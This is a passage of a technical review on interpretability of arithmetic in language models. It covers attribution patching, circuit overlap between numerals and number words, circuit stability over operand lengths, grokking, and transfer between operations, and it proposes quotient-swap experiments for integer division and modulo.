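Changing the quotient inside a model, as in the earlier example of 1025 mod 57, would give much better evidence than its errors. If a model answers 47 mod 9 by finding the quotient q = 5 first, and we replace q with another quotient q′ but leave a and b unchanged, the answer becomes

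r′ = a − bq′ = r + b(q − q′).

When q′ = 4, this equals 2 + 9 × (5 − 4) = 11. A model that finds the remainder from the position of 47 on a circle of period 9 does not use the quotient, so its answer should still be 2.

The 4 can come from an integer-division prompt such as 43 // 9. The prompt 38 // 9 also gives 4 but is a worse donor, because 38 mod 9 is 2, the same as the original answer. With 43 // 9, each outcome gives a different number: 11 if the model uses the new quotient, 7 (43 mod 9) if the swap also carries over the dividend, 4 if the swap carries over a finished answer, and 2 if the swap has no effect.

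Researchers would first need to find the part of the hidden state that holds the quotient and confirm that swapping it changes the answer to 47 // 9 from 5 to 4. A successful probe would not be enough, since Darade and Thorat found a decodable quotient that their networks did not pass on to the output. The quotient is also the answer to 47 // 9, so the search should cover layers before the answer is ready for output. Researchers should then repeat the swap into 47 mod 9 at several layers, because the answer may stay at 2 even in a quotient-first model if the swap comes before the model computes the quotient or after it has subtracted 45.

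For the same reason, an answer of 2 would not prove that the model uses a circle. Repeated subtraction and many sets of approximate rules also work without a stored quotient. In the network that Merrill and Sabharwal describe, the quotient and the remainder reach the final token together, so swapping only the quotient would leave the remainder at 2, even though the network had used quotients to find it.

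Like 341 in the earlier example, 11 is not a valid remainder, so a model may be unable to write it even if it uses the quotient. Researchers could check whether the score of 11 rises more than the scores of 10 and 12, even if 11 does not become the preferred answer. They could also swap the dividend, alone and together with the quotient, at a point where the model has computed the quotient but not the remainder:

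| Swapped in from 43 // 9 | Quotient first | Circle of period 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotient only | 47 − 36 = 11 | 2 |
| Dividend only | 43 − 45 = −2 | 7 |
| Both | 43 − 36 = 7 | 7 |

If the model finds the quotient first, the new dividend should produce 7 only together with the new quotient. If it uses a circle, the new dividend should produce 7 with or without the new quotient. Since 7 is a valid remainder, the model would not have to write an answer it had never seen in training.

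## Whether shared circuits predict success on new formats and lengths

The last premise of the inference is that a model with shared internals will succeed on unseen related tasks. Nobody seems to have tested this on integer division and modulo, so the closest evidence comes from smaller changes to a problem, such as writing a sum in words or using longer numbers. Many language models can work out 44 + 22 but not "forty-four plus twenty-two". Several groups have asked whether a model's circuits can be used to predict when its skill will carry over.

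### Attribution patching

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Measuring the importance of every neuron by activation patching would require running the model once per neuron for every problem. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive an output is to small changes in each value inside the network.

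In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) applied the method to pairs of problems such as x = "44 + 22 =" and x′ = "44 − 22 =". Suppose the model answers 66 and 22. Its preference for the first answer on a prompt z is

m(z) = log P(66 | z) − log P(22 | z),

which the researchers rescale to be 1 on the plus prompt and 0 on the minus prompt:

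M(z) = (m(z) − m(x′)) / (m(x) − m(x′)).

Activation patching would run the model on 44 − 22, give one neuron the activation it has on 44 + 22, and measure how far M rises. Attribution patching estimates the rise as

attribution = (a(x) − a(x′)) × slope of M with respect to a,

where a is the neuron's activation and the slope comes from the minus prompt. If the activation is 2.5 on the plus prompt and 0.5 on the minus prompt, and the slope is 0.03, the attribution is 0.06. Patching this neuron should then restore about 6% of the preference.

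The formula uses the two answers the model gives, whether or not they are correct. If it used the correct answers instead, the method would look for neurons that favour an answer the model may never give. This matters for formats in which the model is usually wrong.

The estimate assumes that M changes in a straight line as the activation changes. If M were the square of the activation, moving the activation from 1 to 3 would raise M by 8, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate would be 2 × 2 = 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from non-linear steps later in the network and little of it from the patched component itself. They correct the estimate with a second-order term,

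corrected estimate = slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²,

where δ is the change in activation. In the example this gives 4 + 4 = 8. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

Without such a correction, the errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared attribution patching's estimates with the effects of real patches on connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) describes important components that the estimates miss, for example because positive and negative effects cancel out. Results from attribution patching therefore need checking with real patches.

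### Overlap and loading

De Varda's team scored every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt, averaged the scores over all problems in a format, and kept the top 1%. They call the set for problems in numerals the numeric circuit. They then measured how much another format's circuit overlaps with it by the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

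J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

In a model with 1,000 neurons, each circuit would have ten. If the circuits for numerals and English shared three neurons, they would contain 17 different neurons in total, and the index would be 3/17, or about 0.18. Two random circuits of this relative size would score about 0.005.

Overlap compares whole formats. To study single problems, the researchers used loading, the sum of one problem's attributions over the neurons in the numeric circuit. If the loading is 0.20 on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", patching all of those neurons together should restore about a fifth of the model's preference, provided the straight-line assumption holds.

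### Numerals and number words in 13 models

The study covered 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to continue text but not trained further as assistants. Each model received one solved example and then had to answer directly.

The 2,000 problems were additions and subtractions with two or three numbers of two or three digits each, and half required a carry. Every problem appeared once in numerals and once in number words in each language, so 44 also appeared as "forty-four" in English, "cuarenta y cuatro" in Spanish and "quarantaquattro" in Italian.

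| | Numerals | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 87.4% | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Mean overlap with the numeric circuit | – | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models | – | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the numeral and English circuits shared about a quarter of their neurons. The Spanish and Italian circuits shared about 14% and 13% with the numeral circuit. In every model, the formats with more overlap also had higher accuracy, except that some models did equally well on two of the word formats. Models with more overlap between their English and numeral circuits also tended to be better at English problems, and the same was true of Spanish.

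The researchers then compared individual problems within each model. In every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers, solved problems had a higher average loading than the ones the model got wrong. Loading correlated positively and significantly with correctness in 12 of 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. If a model solves 36.4% of the problems, a correlation of 0.38 means that the average loadings of solved and unsolved problems differ by about 0.8 standard deviations.

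### Failure is easier to predict than success

The model almost always got problems with low loadings wrong. Accuracy rose with loading, but so did the uncertainty about whether an answer would be right. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is greatest at 50%, so the model was still far from certain to solve problems with high loadings.

We should expect this if the numeric circuit is one necessary part of a longer process. The model also has to read the number words before the circuit can work on them, and then write the result in words. Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes with months fit this pattern, since it often computes the right sum but fails to convert it into a month.

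The asymmetry is partly a result of low accuracy. If a model solves 6.8% of Italian problems, always predicting failure will be right 93.2% of the time. To remove this effect, the researchers drew samples for Llama-3.1-8B in which 80% of the answers in each format were correct. Loading on the numeric circuit still correlated with correctness, with coefficients between 0.30 and 0.38, so the relationship does not depend on the model being mostly wrong. But the near-certain failure at low loadings was observed in the original samples.

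The method also predicts success only in a limited sense. To compute a problem's loading, researchers have to run the model on that problem and on its sign-flipped version. They can therefore use the method to judge whether an answer is likely to be right when they have no answer key, but not to predict how a model will do on problems they haven't written yet.

### Comparison with probes and answer entropy

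Simpler signals than loading might work just as well if the purpose is only to predict mistakes. De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four such signals on Llama-3.1-8B. Two were probes trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly from its hidden states or MLP activations. The other two were the average log probability of the model's answer and the entropy of its next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

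A single regression on all five signals divided the explained variance in correctness among them. Loading accounted for 11.0% of the variance in English, 5.3% in Spanish and 6.0% in Italian, while entropy accounted for 11.9%, 20.4% and 11.1%. Loading still contributed significantly in all three languages with the other signals included, and it did at least as well as either probe.

The comparison put the probes at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained them on 2,000 problems in numerals and then applied them to words. The probes worked very well on numerals (AUROC of 0.93 and 0.92). Probes trained on number-word problems would probably have done better on words, but they would need labelled answers in each language, which loading does not. Entropy also needs no labels and takes much less compute than loading, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants to catch errors.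 Loading has the advantage of connecting the errors to particular neurons.

### Circuit stability across operand lengths

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Alan Sun, 2025) examines longer numbers. It starts from the idea that a model with a separate algorithm for each input length must eventually fail because it can hold only a limited number of them, whereas a model that applies one circuit at every length does not have this limit.

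To measure this, Sun gives every connection e in the network a score instead of deciding whether it belongs to the circuit:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)],

where L measures the model's error. "Without e" means that the connection carries activations from a different problem. The list of all these scores is a "soft circuit". Two soft circuits are similar if they rank the connections in a similar order, which Sun measures with Spearman's rank correlation, K. A task can be divided into subtasks in several ways, and a model is ε-circuit stable if, for each of these ways,

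average of K(c_s, c_s′) > ε,

where s and s′ are two subtasks drawn at random.

Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, with one to eight digits in each number. This gives 64 subtasks, such as adding a two-digit number to an eight-digit one. Sun estimated the scores with a refined form of attribution patching that averages the slope over several points between the two prompts.

When Sun linked subtasks whose soft circuits correlated at 0.6 or more, they formed roughly five families:

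- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit.

The model does not seem to treat a + b and b + a alike, since exchanging the lengths of the two numbers affected both the circuit and the accuracy. Subtasks with a longer first number fell into different families from those with a longer second number. Sun tested the model on 1,000 problems per subtask and found that it was generally more accurate when the first number was longer. In some cases, exchanging the lengths changed the accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

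The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks form one family, and as the threshold approaches 1 each becomes its own family. The split between subtasks with a longer first number and those with a longer second number is more robust, because it appears at about 0.53 and persists at higher thresholds. The five groups also appeared in a two-dimensional map of the soft circuits, which uses no threshold.

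The evidence linking circuit similarity to accuracy is weaker. A direct test would take the 28 pairs of subtasks that differ only in which number comes first and check whether the pairs with the least similar circuits have the largest accuracy gaps. Sun compares the families with a chart of accuracies but does not report that correlation. Within families, Sun fits curves that predict accuracy from the number of digits, with an R² above 0.99. In the equal-length family, though, the curve has three adjustable parameters and only eight points to fit, so it would closely fit most smoothly falling sequences.

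The layout of the prompt might also explain both findings. Swapping the numbers changes how far apart the matching digits are, which could affect both which connections matter and how often the model makes mistakes.

#### When different circuits are desirable

Another of Sun's experiments shows that a change of circuit can accompany either failure or success. The small model phi-1.5 evaluated expressions made of "True", "False" and logical operators. When "not" is the only operator, adding brackets never changes the answer. Yet when Sun added brackets, phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits and its accuracy fell by 40%.

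When an expression contains "and", brackets can change its value. For example, "not (True and False)" is true but "(not True) and False" is false. Here too the model used different circuits, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Sun concludes that we need to know whether two tasks should share a procedure before we can judge whether a difference between their circuits is a fault.

For integer division and modulo, we don't know this, because a model can answer both correctly with or without a shared procedure.

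### Other explanations for the correlations

With only 13 models, the correlations between overlap and accuracy are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the English correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.34 to 0.92, and the one for the Italian correlation of 0.47 runs from about −0.11 to 0.81. The Italian result is therefore consistent with no relationship or with one as strong as in English. Four of the models belong to the Qwen3 family and three to the Llama 3 family, so the models are not fully independent.

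General competence may explain part of the relationship between overlap and accuracy. A larger or better-trained model is probably better at Spanish, makes fewer arithmetic errors and has more orderly internals, so both could rise together without either causing the other. De Varda's team does not report correlations that control for model size or numeral accuracy. The amount of training data in each language could also explain the order of the formats, because models usually train on much more English than Italian.

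The results for single problems avoid this objection, since they compare problems within one model. But easier problems, such as two-digit sums without a carry, might produce cleaner activity in the numeric circuit than harder ones, such as sums of three three-digit numbers. The regression with five signals did not include the number of digits, terms or carries. Entropy and the probes probably capture some of the difficulty, but a better test would be whether loading still predicts correctness among problems of the same kind.

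Low accuracy could also cause low overlap. The Italian circuit comes mostly from wrong answers, so it may differ from the numeric circuit because it contains the neurons behind those mistakes. The researchers tested a related possibility on Llama-3.1-8B by locating the numeric circuit separately on problems the model got right and problems it got wrong. Loading on the circuit from correctly answered problems correlated with correctness at 0.38 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.38 in Italian. For the circuit from wrongly answered problems, the correlations were −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10. That circuit may also be noisier, because it came from 400 problems rather than 1,600.

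They also repeated the analysis with each format's circuit as the reference, using the samples with 80% correct answers. Every circuit predicted correctness in every format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. Even a circuit found on Italian problems therefore predicts correctness in other formats if the model solves most of those Italian problems. The researchers take this as a sign that all four formats use one arithmetic circuit to different degrees. They do not report the overlaps between circuits from these balanced samples. If English still overlapped more with numerals than Italian did when accuracy was equal, low accuracy could not explain Italian's smaller overlap.

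### A check with real patches

The strongest reply to doubts about attribution patching comes from de Varda and colleagues, who patched the neurons directly. In all 13 models, they ran the minus version of each number-word problem but gave the neurons in the numeric circuit their activations from the plus version. They then measured how much of the preference for the original answer returned. As a control, they patched the same number of random neurons in each layer.

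The patches restored more of the preference on problems that the model answered correctly. The correlation between restoration and correctness was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and significant in 32. It was much larger for the numeric circuit than for random neurons in all three languages. Combinations with a strong correlation in this experiment also tended to have a strong one in the original analysis (r = 0.74).

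The neurons in the numeric circuit influence the answers, and more so on problems that the model solves, so the results for single problems are not a product of the straight-line approximation. The experiment did not test the overlap figures, which still depend on attribution scores.

It also doesn't answer the objection about difficulty. The researchers intervened on the neurons, but they only observed which problems had both a large effect and a correct answer. To show that using the circuit leads to success, they would have to make a model use the circuit on problems it gets wrong and check whether it then gets them right. The earlier experiment that copied activations between equations, code and word problems in Llama-3-8B comes close to this test, but it may simply have copied the answer.

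### How the circuit depends on the method

Different methods can find quite different circuits for the same task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two attribution methods on six tasks, including addition, in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 0.16 when they were single neurons. The second figure is close to the 0.145 overlap between the circuits for numerals and English. The two studies' circuits differ in size, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but changing the method may change the circuit about as much as changing the format does.

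The neurons also vary from one problem to the next. Li and Subramani located a circuit for each prompt and looked for neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. These made up a median of only 3.9% of a prompt's circuit with one method and 4.5% with the other. An average over 2,000 problems may therefore leave out most of the neurons that matter for any particular problem.

Circuits made of whole components are much more consistent, but they are hardly specific to a task. With the first method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits, compared with 29.4 points for circuits made of single neurons. This supports the number-word study, which used neurons, and is a reason not to read too much into Sun's evidence, which used shared connections between whole components.

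As with the lists of addition and subtraction neurons, we need to know how high the overlap between circuits could be. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, split a set of problems of one type into halves and located a circuit on each. The two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58 despite the identical task, while two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of 0.026. The number-word study does not report this overlap between halves, so we cannot tell how close the English figure of 0.145 is to the maximum.

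### Shared circuits without equal success

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, also compared numerals with English number words, and their results fit the view that sharing a circuit is not enough. They used problems with three numbers, such as 2 × 1 + 3, and kept the top 2.5% of connections for each format. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations on all other connections with those from a different problem and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none.

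| Model | Accuracy, numerals | Accuracy, words | Words with their own circuit | Words with the numeral circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 85.2% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.8% | 77.2% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 60.0% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2% | 45.4% | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.6% | 41.2% | 0.31 | 0.36 |

In every model, the circuit for numerals worked almost as well on number words as the circuit for number words did, and in Gemma-2-2B it worked better. Yet accuracy was 11 to 37 percentage points lower on number words than on numerals. The models with the best transfer did not have the smallest drops. Qwen3-4B's two circuits were nearly interchangeable, but its accuracy fell by 32 points, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 11 with slightly worse transfer.

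Part of this transfer has little to do with calculation. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for writing an expression in words, without calculating its value, scored 0.42 on number-word arithmetic, and the circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" after a noun scored 0.23. Much of the numeral circuit's contribution may therefore be reading numbers and passing information along. When Kisako and colleagues kept only as many connections as each task needed, the circuits for writing expressions in words did worse on other tasks, which suggests that the larger versions contained connections their own task does not require.

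A model can also solve two formats almost perfectly using quite different circuits. Rai and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several forms of addition. The circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" had an overlap of 0.35, well below the 0.58 for two halves of one set, but the model solved 97.2% of the first kind and 99.8% of the second. It may have done so well on the questions in words because they still used numerals.

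They also checked whether each format's circuit worked on the other format. Of five pairs of addition formats, three had circuits that transferred in both directions and two had circuits that transferred in only one. Across 136 pairs from four tasks and three models, overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that did not transfer.

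Outside arithmetic, *Discursive Circuits* (2025) located circuits for 13 kinds of relation between statements in a text. Any two circuits shared 80 to 120 of their 200 connections, and this overlap did not correlate with how well one circuit worked on the other's relation (r = −0.007). The range of overlap may have been too narrow to reveal a relationship. When the study compared circuits across two schemes for labelling relations, the correlation was 0.44.

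### From shared neurons to a shared procedure

De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that measuring whether two formats use the same neurons does not show what procedure those neurons carry out, even if overlap is reliably linked to accuracy. They also have no theory of when that link should hold. A circuit that works on two kinds of problem may also contain two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed additions with questions about which object is in which box, they obtained a single circuit that worked on both. Only 28% of its connections belonged to the circuits for both tasks, and most of the others belonged to just one.

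Conversely, a model could run the same procedure through different sets of connections. Sun's measure would count these as different circuits. Sun defends this by arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms is less economical and should generalise less well. That is a reasonable assumption about efficient models, but a low score on this measure is not evidence of two procedures.

None of these experiments included integer division or modulo. A change of format is also an easier case than a change of operation, because "forty-four plus twenty-two" and 44 + 22 have the same answer, whereas 47 // 9 and 47 mod 9 do not. Researchers could adapt the method by locating a circuit on integer-division problems that a model solves and measuring how strongly each modulo problem loads on it. They would also need to measure the loading on a circuit for another operation, such as addition, and compare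 modulo problems of similar difficulty.

If loading on the division circuit predicted correct remainders better than loading on the addition circuit, that would suggest that modulo depends on something specific to division. For 47 mod 9, this could be the quotient or a rough comparison of the sizes of 47 and 9, so researchers would still have to swap the quotient to find out which.

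## Whether learning one operation helps with an unseen one

Integer division and modulo differ in more than format, so we also need to know whether learning one operation helps a model with another. Researchers have tested three claims about this, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Part of a network trained on one operation makes a second operation easier to learn.
- Training a network on two operations together lets it solve larger problems in one of them.
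- A model can handle an operation or a symbol that was absent from its training.

None of the experiments below measures transfer between integer division and modulo.

### Reusing frozen parts of a network

Many of these experiments involve grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training problems and only much later answers new ones correctly. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on operations modulo 97 until the networks grokked. They then froze either the embedding (the table of vectors that represent the numbers) or the attention and MLP layers that process those vectors, and trained the rest of each network on a second operation.

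Embeddings from addition sped up learning of subtraction, and vice versa. The multiplication embedding hindered learning of both, and their embeddings hindered learning of multiplication. But with frozen layers, addition and multiplication helped each other, while subtraction layers did not help with any of the three operations.

Addition layers can help with multiplication modulo a prime because this kind of multiplication can be turned into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which has a remainder of 5 when divided by 7, just as 12 does. A network with a new embedding could represent each number by its exponent and use the old layers to add the exponents.

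The table gives the smallest share of all possible problems that a network had to train on to grok a more complicated expression. The lowest share in these tests was 30%.

| New task (mod 97) | From scratch | Addition embedding | Addition layers | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% | never | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | never | 30% | 40% | 30% |
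| (a + b)² | 30% | 30% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | 30% | never | never | never |
| a³ + ab | 90% | never | never | never | never |

So frozen parts reduced the data needed for simple expressions such as 2a + b, but often made higher powers impossible to learn.

The failures are weak evidence that two operations need different procedures, because training may just not have found the right embedding. A network could not relearn subtraction with frozen subtraction layers, even though those layers had worked with a suitable embedding before. Frozen addition layers also failed on a − b but succeeded on 2a − b.

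Two later papers tested transfer from addition to subtraction in other ways. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) froze networks trained on addition modulo 113 and fitted a linear probe to predict a − b. The probe did better on new pairs when the network had grokked addition. *NeuralGrok* (2025) trained a module to reshape the training signal so that a network groks sooner, but a module trained on addition was of limited use for subtraction. A network's representation of numbers may therefore transfer between two operations even if a method for speeding up training does not.

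### One network for three operations

A network that learns several operations at once could build common steps for them from the start. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers on x + y, xy and x² + y² modulo 97. The operations shared every layer except the last. In all 15 combinations of model size and training setting, the network learned all three operations.

Xu then used training gradients to find the ten directions that mattered most for each operation, and removed them. Removing the addition directions lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points but left accuracy on the other two operations within 1% of its original level. The overlap between the operations' directions was only 0.06 to 0.12. On the usual measure, two random sets of ten directions in a 128-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.08, so the operations' directions overlapped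 little more than random ones would.

Xu recorded how the weights moved during training. Cancelling the movement along any one of the three main directions ruined all three operations. The network therefore used the same weights for all three but kept the operations separate in its activations, so shared weights alone would be poor evidence of a shared procedure.

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) looked for reuse in a similar network. Because x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, a network could compute x² + y² from addition and multiplication. Xu nudged the weights along the main directions of training and recorded which inputs this affected most. For addition, the effect varied with the sum as a wave with one main frequency. That frequency accounted for 9% of the pattern for x² + y² when a network learned x² + y² alone, and 20% when it learned all three operations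 together. An even spread over all frequencies would give each about 2%.

This is some evidence of reuse, but the removal experiment is evidence against it. If the network had to add x and y as a step in computing x² + y², damaging addition should have damaged x² + y² too. The test was only partial, since most of the network's ability to add survived.

If the network reused anything across operations, it did not learn faster as a result. Networks trained on a single operation grokked within 5,000 steps, while the network trained on all three needed 17,900 steps for addition, 24,800 for multiplication and 30,500 for x² + y². The two set-ups may have differed in more than the number of operations.

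### Learning a new task from twenty examples

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, came closer to the case of division. They trained four-layer transformers on up to sixteen whole-number tasks, including modulo and integer division, and then trained them further on a few examples of a task they had left out. Because both operations were among the training tasks, the study did not test whether learning one helps with the other.

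The clearest result is for computing n − 1, which is closely related to one of the training tasks, n + 1. The table gives accuracy on n − 1 after twenty examples.

| Earlier training | Accuracy on n − 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Four tasks, without n + 1 | 0.27% |
| Eight tasks, including n + 1 | 72.24% |
| The same eight, with n + 1 removed | 16.62% |
| Sixteen tasks, including n + 1 | 21.02% |
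| Sixteen tasks, trained for twice as long | 36.12% |

The related task made a large difference, but some of the drop from 72% to 17% could come from the extra training the remaining seven tasks get when it is removed. Replacing the related task with an unrelated one would have been a better control. Results also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 10 to 13 points in the two cases that differ only in n + 1.

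Learning transferred much less well to tasks that combine several steps. Modular addition, (x + y) mod m, combines two operations that are both on the list of training tasks, but the network trained on eight tasks reached only 8.20% on it after twenty examples. For the least common multiple, which equals xy divided by the greatest common divisor of x and y, it reached 0.85%. One likely reason is that some of the steps were already unreliable, since these networks were poor at multiplication.

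Meng and colleagues also fitted probes for the unseen tasks. The average R² rose steadily from 0.200 for networks trained on one task to 0.371 for those trained on sixteen, so information about these tasks became easier to decode. Yet the sixteen-task network learned n − 1, the most successful case of transfer, less well than the eight-task network did.

### Longer problems through joint training

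A transformer that learns to add numbers of up to 16 digits usually fails on longer ones. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on longer problems of a related kind would help. They trained six-layer transformers on additions of up to 16 digits and two related tasks of up to 32 digits, writing all numbers in reverse so that the units come first.

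One auxiliary task was to add each column and ignore the carries, and the other was to mark where carries occur. For 57 + 68, ignoring carries gives 15, the carries are worth 110, and the two together make 125. The tasks are closely related to division, because a column with digits a and b and an incoming carry c produces

answer digit = (a + b + c) mod 10

next carry = ⌊(a + b + c) / 10⌋.

The first auxiliary task practises the remainder, without the incoming carry, and the second practises the quotient.

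Networks trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits. With the auxiliary tasks, the best runs could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Long subtractions helped as well. Copying the first number did not, so the networks needed more than exposure to long inputs. The gain was also limited in several ways:

- The five runs of each experiment, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave very different results.
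- Accuracy remained low beyond 32 digits, the limit of the auxiliary tasks.
- Transfer worked best when neither task's maximum length was more than twice the other's.
- Using only one of the auxiliary tasks helped less, especially if it was the one about carries.

SmolLM-360M, a small pretrained language model, showed similar transfer.

Cai and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism. They disabled each of the network's 36 attention heads in turn by replacing its output with an average, and recorded how much performance on each task fell. The network's performance on long additions rose and fell during training, and when it was high, addition and the auxiliary task tended to depend on the same heads. Addition and copying showed no such relationship.

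This is a correlation, and part of it may be an artefact of the measurement. If a network already gets nearly every long addition wrong, disabling a head cannot lower its accuracy much, so addition will seem to depend on different heads from the auxiliary task. Comparing the heads only on short additions, which the network solves throughout, would avoid this problem.

It is also unclear what the networks carried over from the auxiliary tasks. To add, a network must match each digit with the one in the same column of the other number, while copying requires it to follow only one number. The auxiliary tasks may have taught the network to line up digits over longer distances rather than to calculate with them. Attention heads move information between positions, so the reuse of heads fits this explanation well.

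Joint training can also bring little benefit, or do harm. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), state space models, an alternative to transformers, learned to multiply using external tools. Training them on addition as well improved multiplication of longer numbers slightly after 250 training steps and not at all after 800. In the study by Meng and colleagues, increasing the number of tasks from eight to sixteen lowered accuracy on addition from 86% to 35%, because the total amount of training stayed the same. On numbers of seven to ten digits, the networks scored zero on addition and subtraction whatever else they had learned.

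### Operations and symbols absent from training

For the third claim, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (*Nothing from Something*, 2026) trained models on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13 and left out every problem that contained zero or had zero as its answer. The symbol 0 appeared in training only at the end of answers such as 10. The test problems included 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

Models with 800,000 and 124 million parameters did not learn to solve them, however long they trained and whether or not they had first trained on English text. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B also failed when the researchers replaced the digits with new symbols so that the models could not use what they had already learned about zero.

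This changed when some of the training problems contained zero. With 64 such problems out of 10,000, the 124-million-parameter model with language training solved over 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved over 90%. The same model without language training needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. The text used for language training contained no arithmetic and almost no numerals, so the benefit must have come from language more generally.

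Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the other digits. The middle digits were easiest to handle without examples, while 0 and 9 were hardest. The middle digits also had more neighbours with similar vectors, as measured by cosine similarity. This suggests that the model could handle new numbers that fell between those it knew, but not numbers outside that range. The result is one of the few in which similar representations coincided with success on something new, although the evidence is only a correlation across ten digits.

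The failure on zero may have less to do with arithmetic than with the symbol. Before 2 + 6 + 0, the model had never used 0 as a number to be added, so nothing in training had pushed it to store a useful vector for 0 in that role. A model that learned integer division would have the same problem with an unknown symbol for modulo. Even if it divided perfectly, it would have no way to determine whether to output the quotient or the remainder. Pretrained language models have learned the word "modulo", so the harder question for them is whether they connect it to the right steps.

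Examples in the prompt can supply the missing meaning. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on tasks of the form

z = ax + by mod 29.

The model was not given a and b, and had to work them out from examples of x, y and z. If z is 2 when x = 1 and y = 0, and 3 when x = 0 and y = 1, then z must be 4 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 23 when x = 4 and y = 5. There are 841 possible tasks, one for each choice of a and b. Models trained on few tasks could solve only those, but models trained on about 256 or more could also solve tasks they had not trained on.

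He et al. suggest that a model trained on few tasks memorises them and picks the one that fits, while a model trained on many has to find a general method. Performance on the training tasks fell when this change happened. In a six-layer model trained on 256 tasks, the ability to solve unseen tasks also faded with further training. The unseen tasks differed from the training tasks only in the values of a and b, so solving them resembles going from one divisor to another more than going from integer division to modulo.

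In another experiment, Meng and colleagues trained networks on up to sixteen properties of permutations (orderings of a list) and tested them on sixteen others without examples. Training on a variety of properties was not enough for the networks to handle the unseen ones. Those trained on sixteen properties scored 16.72%, while always giving the most common answer for each property would have scored 32.83%.

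### Decodable sums and longer numbers

Success on a new range of numbers is a separate problem from success on a new operation. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* approaches the range problem through an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite set of past answers can show which rule the person was following.

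The study compares ordinary fine-tuning on addition with an auxiliary method, which adds Fourier features of each number to the model's input and trains the hidden states to encode facts such as the length of the answer and the pattern of carries. In Llama-3.2-1B, the auxiliary method raised a probe's accuracy on (a + b) mod 10 from 12.7%, close to guessing, to 84.8%. A third method, "digit alignment", marks each digit's column. The table shows how often the models gave the exact sum.

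| Model and training | Lengths in training | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary (up to 15 digits) | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, auxiliary | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary (up to 20 digits) | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, auxiliary | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, digit alignment | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

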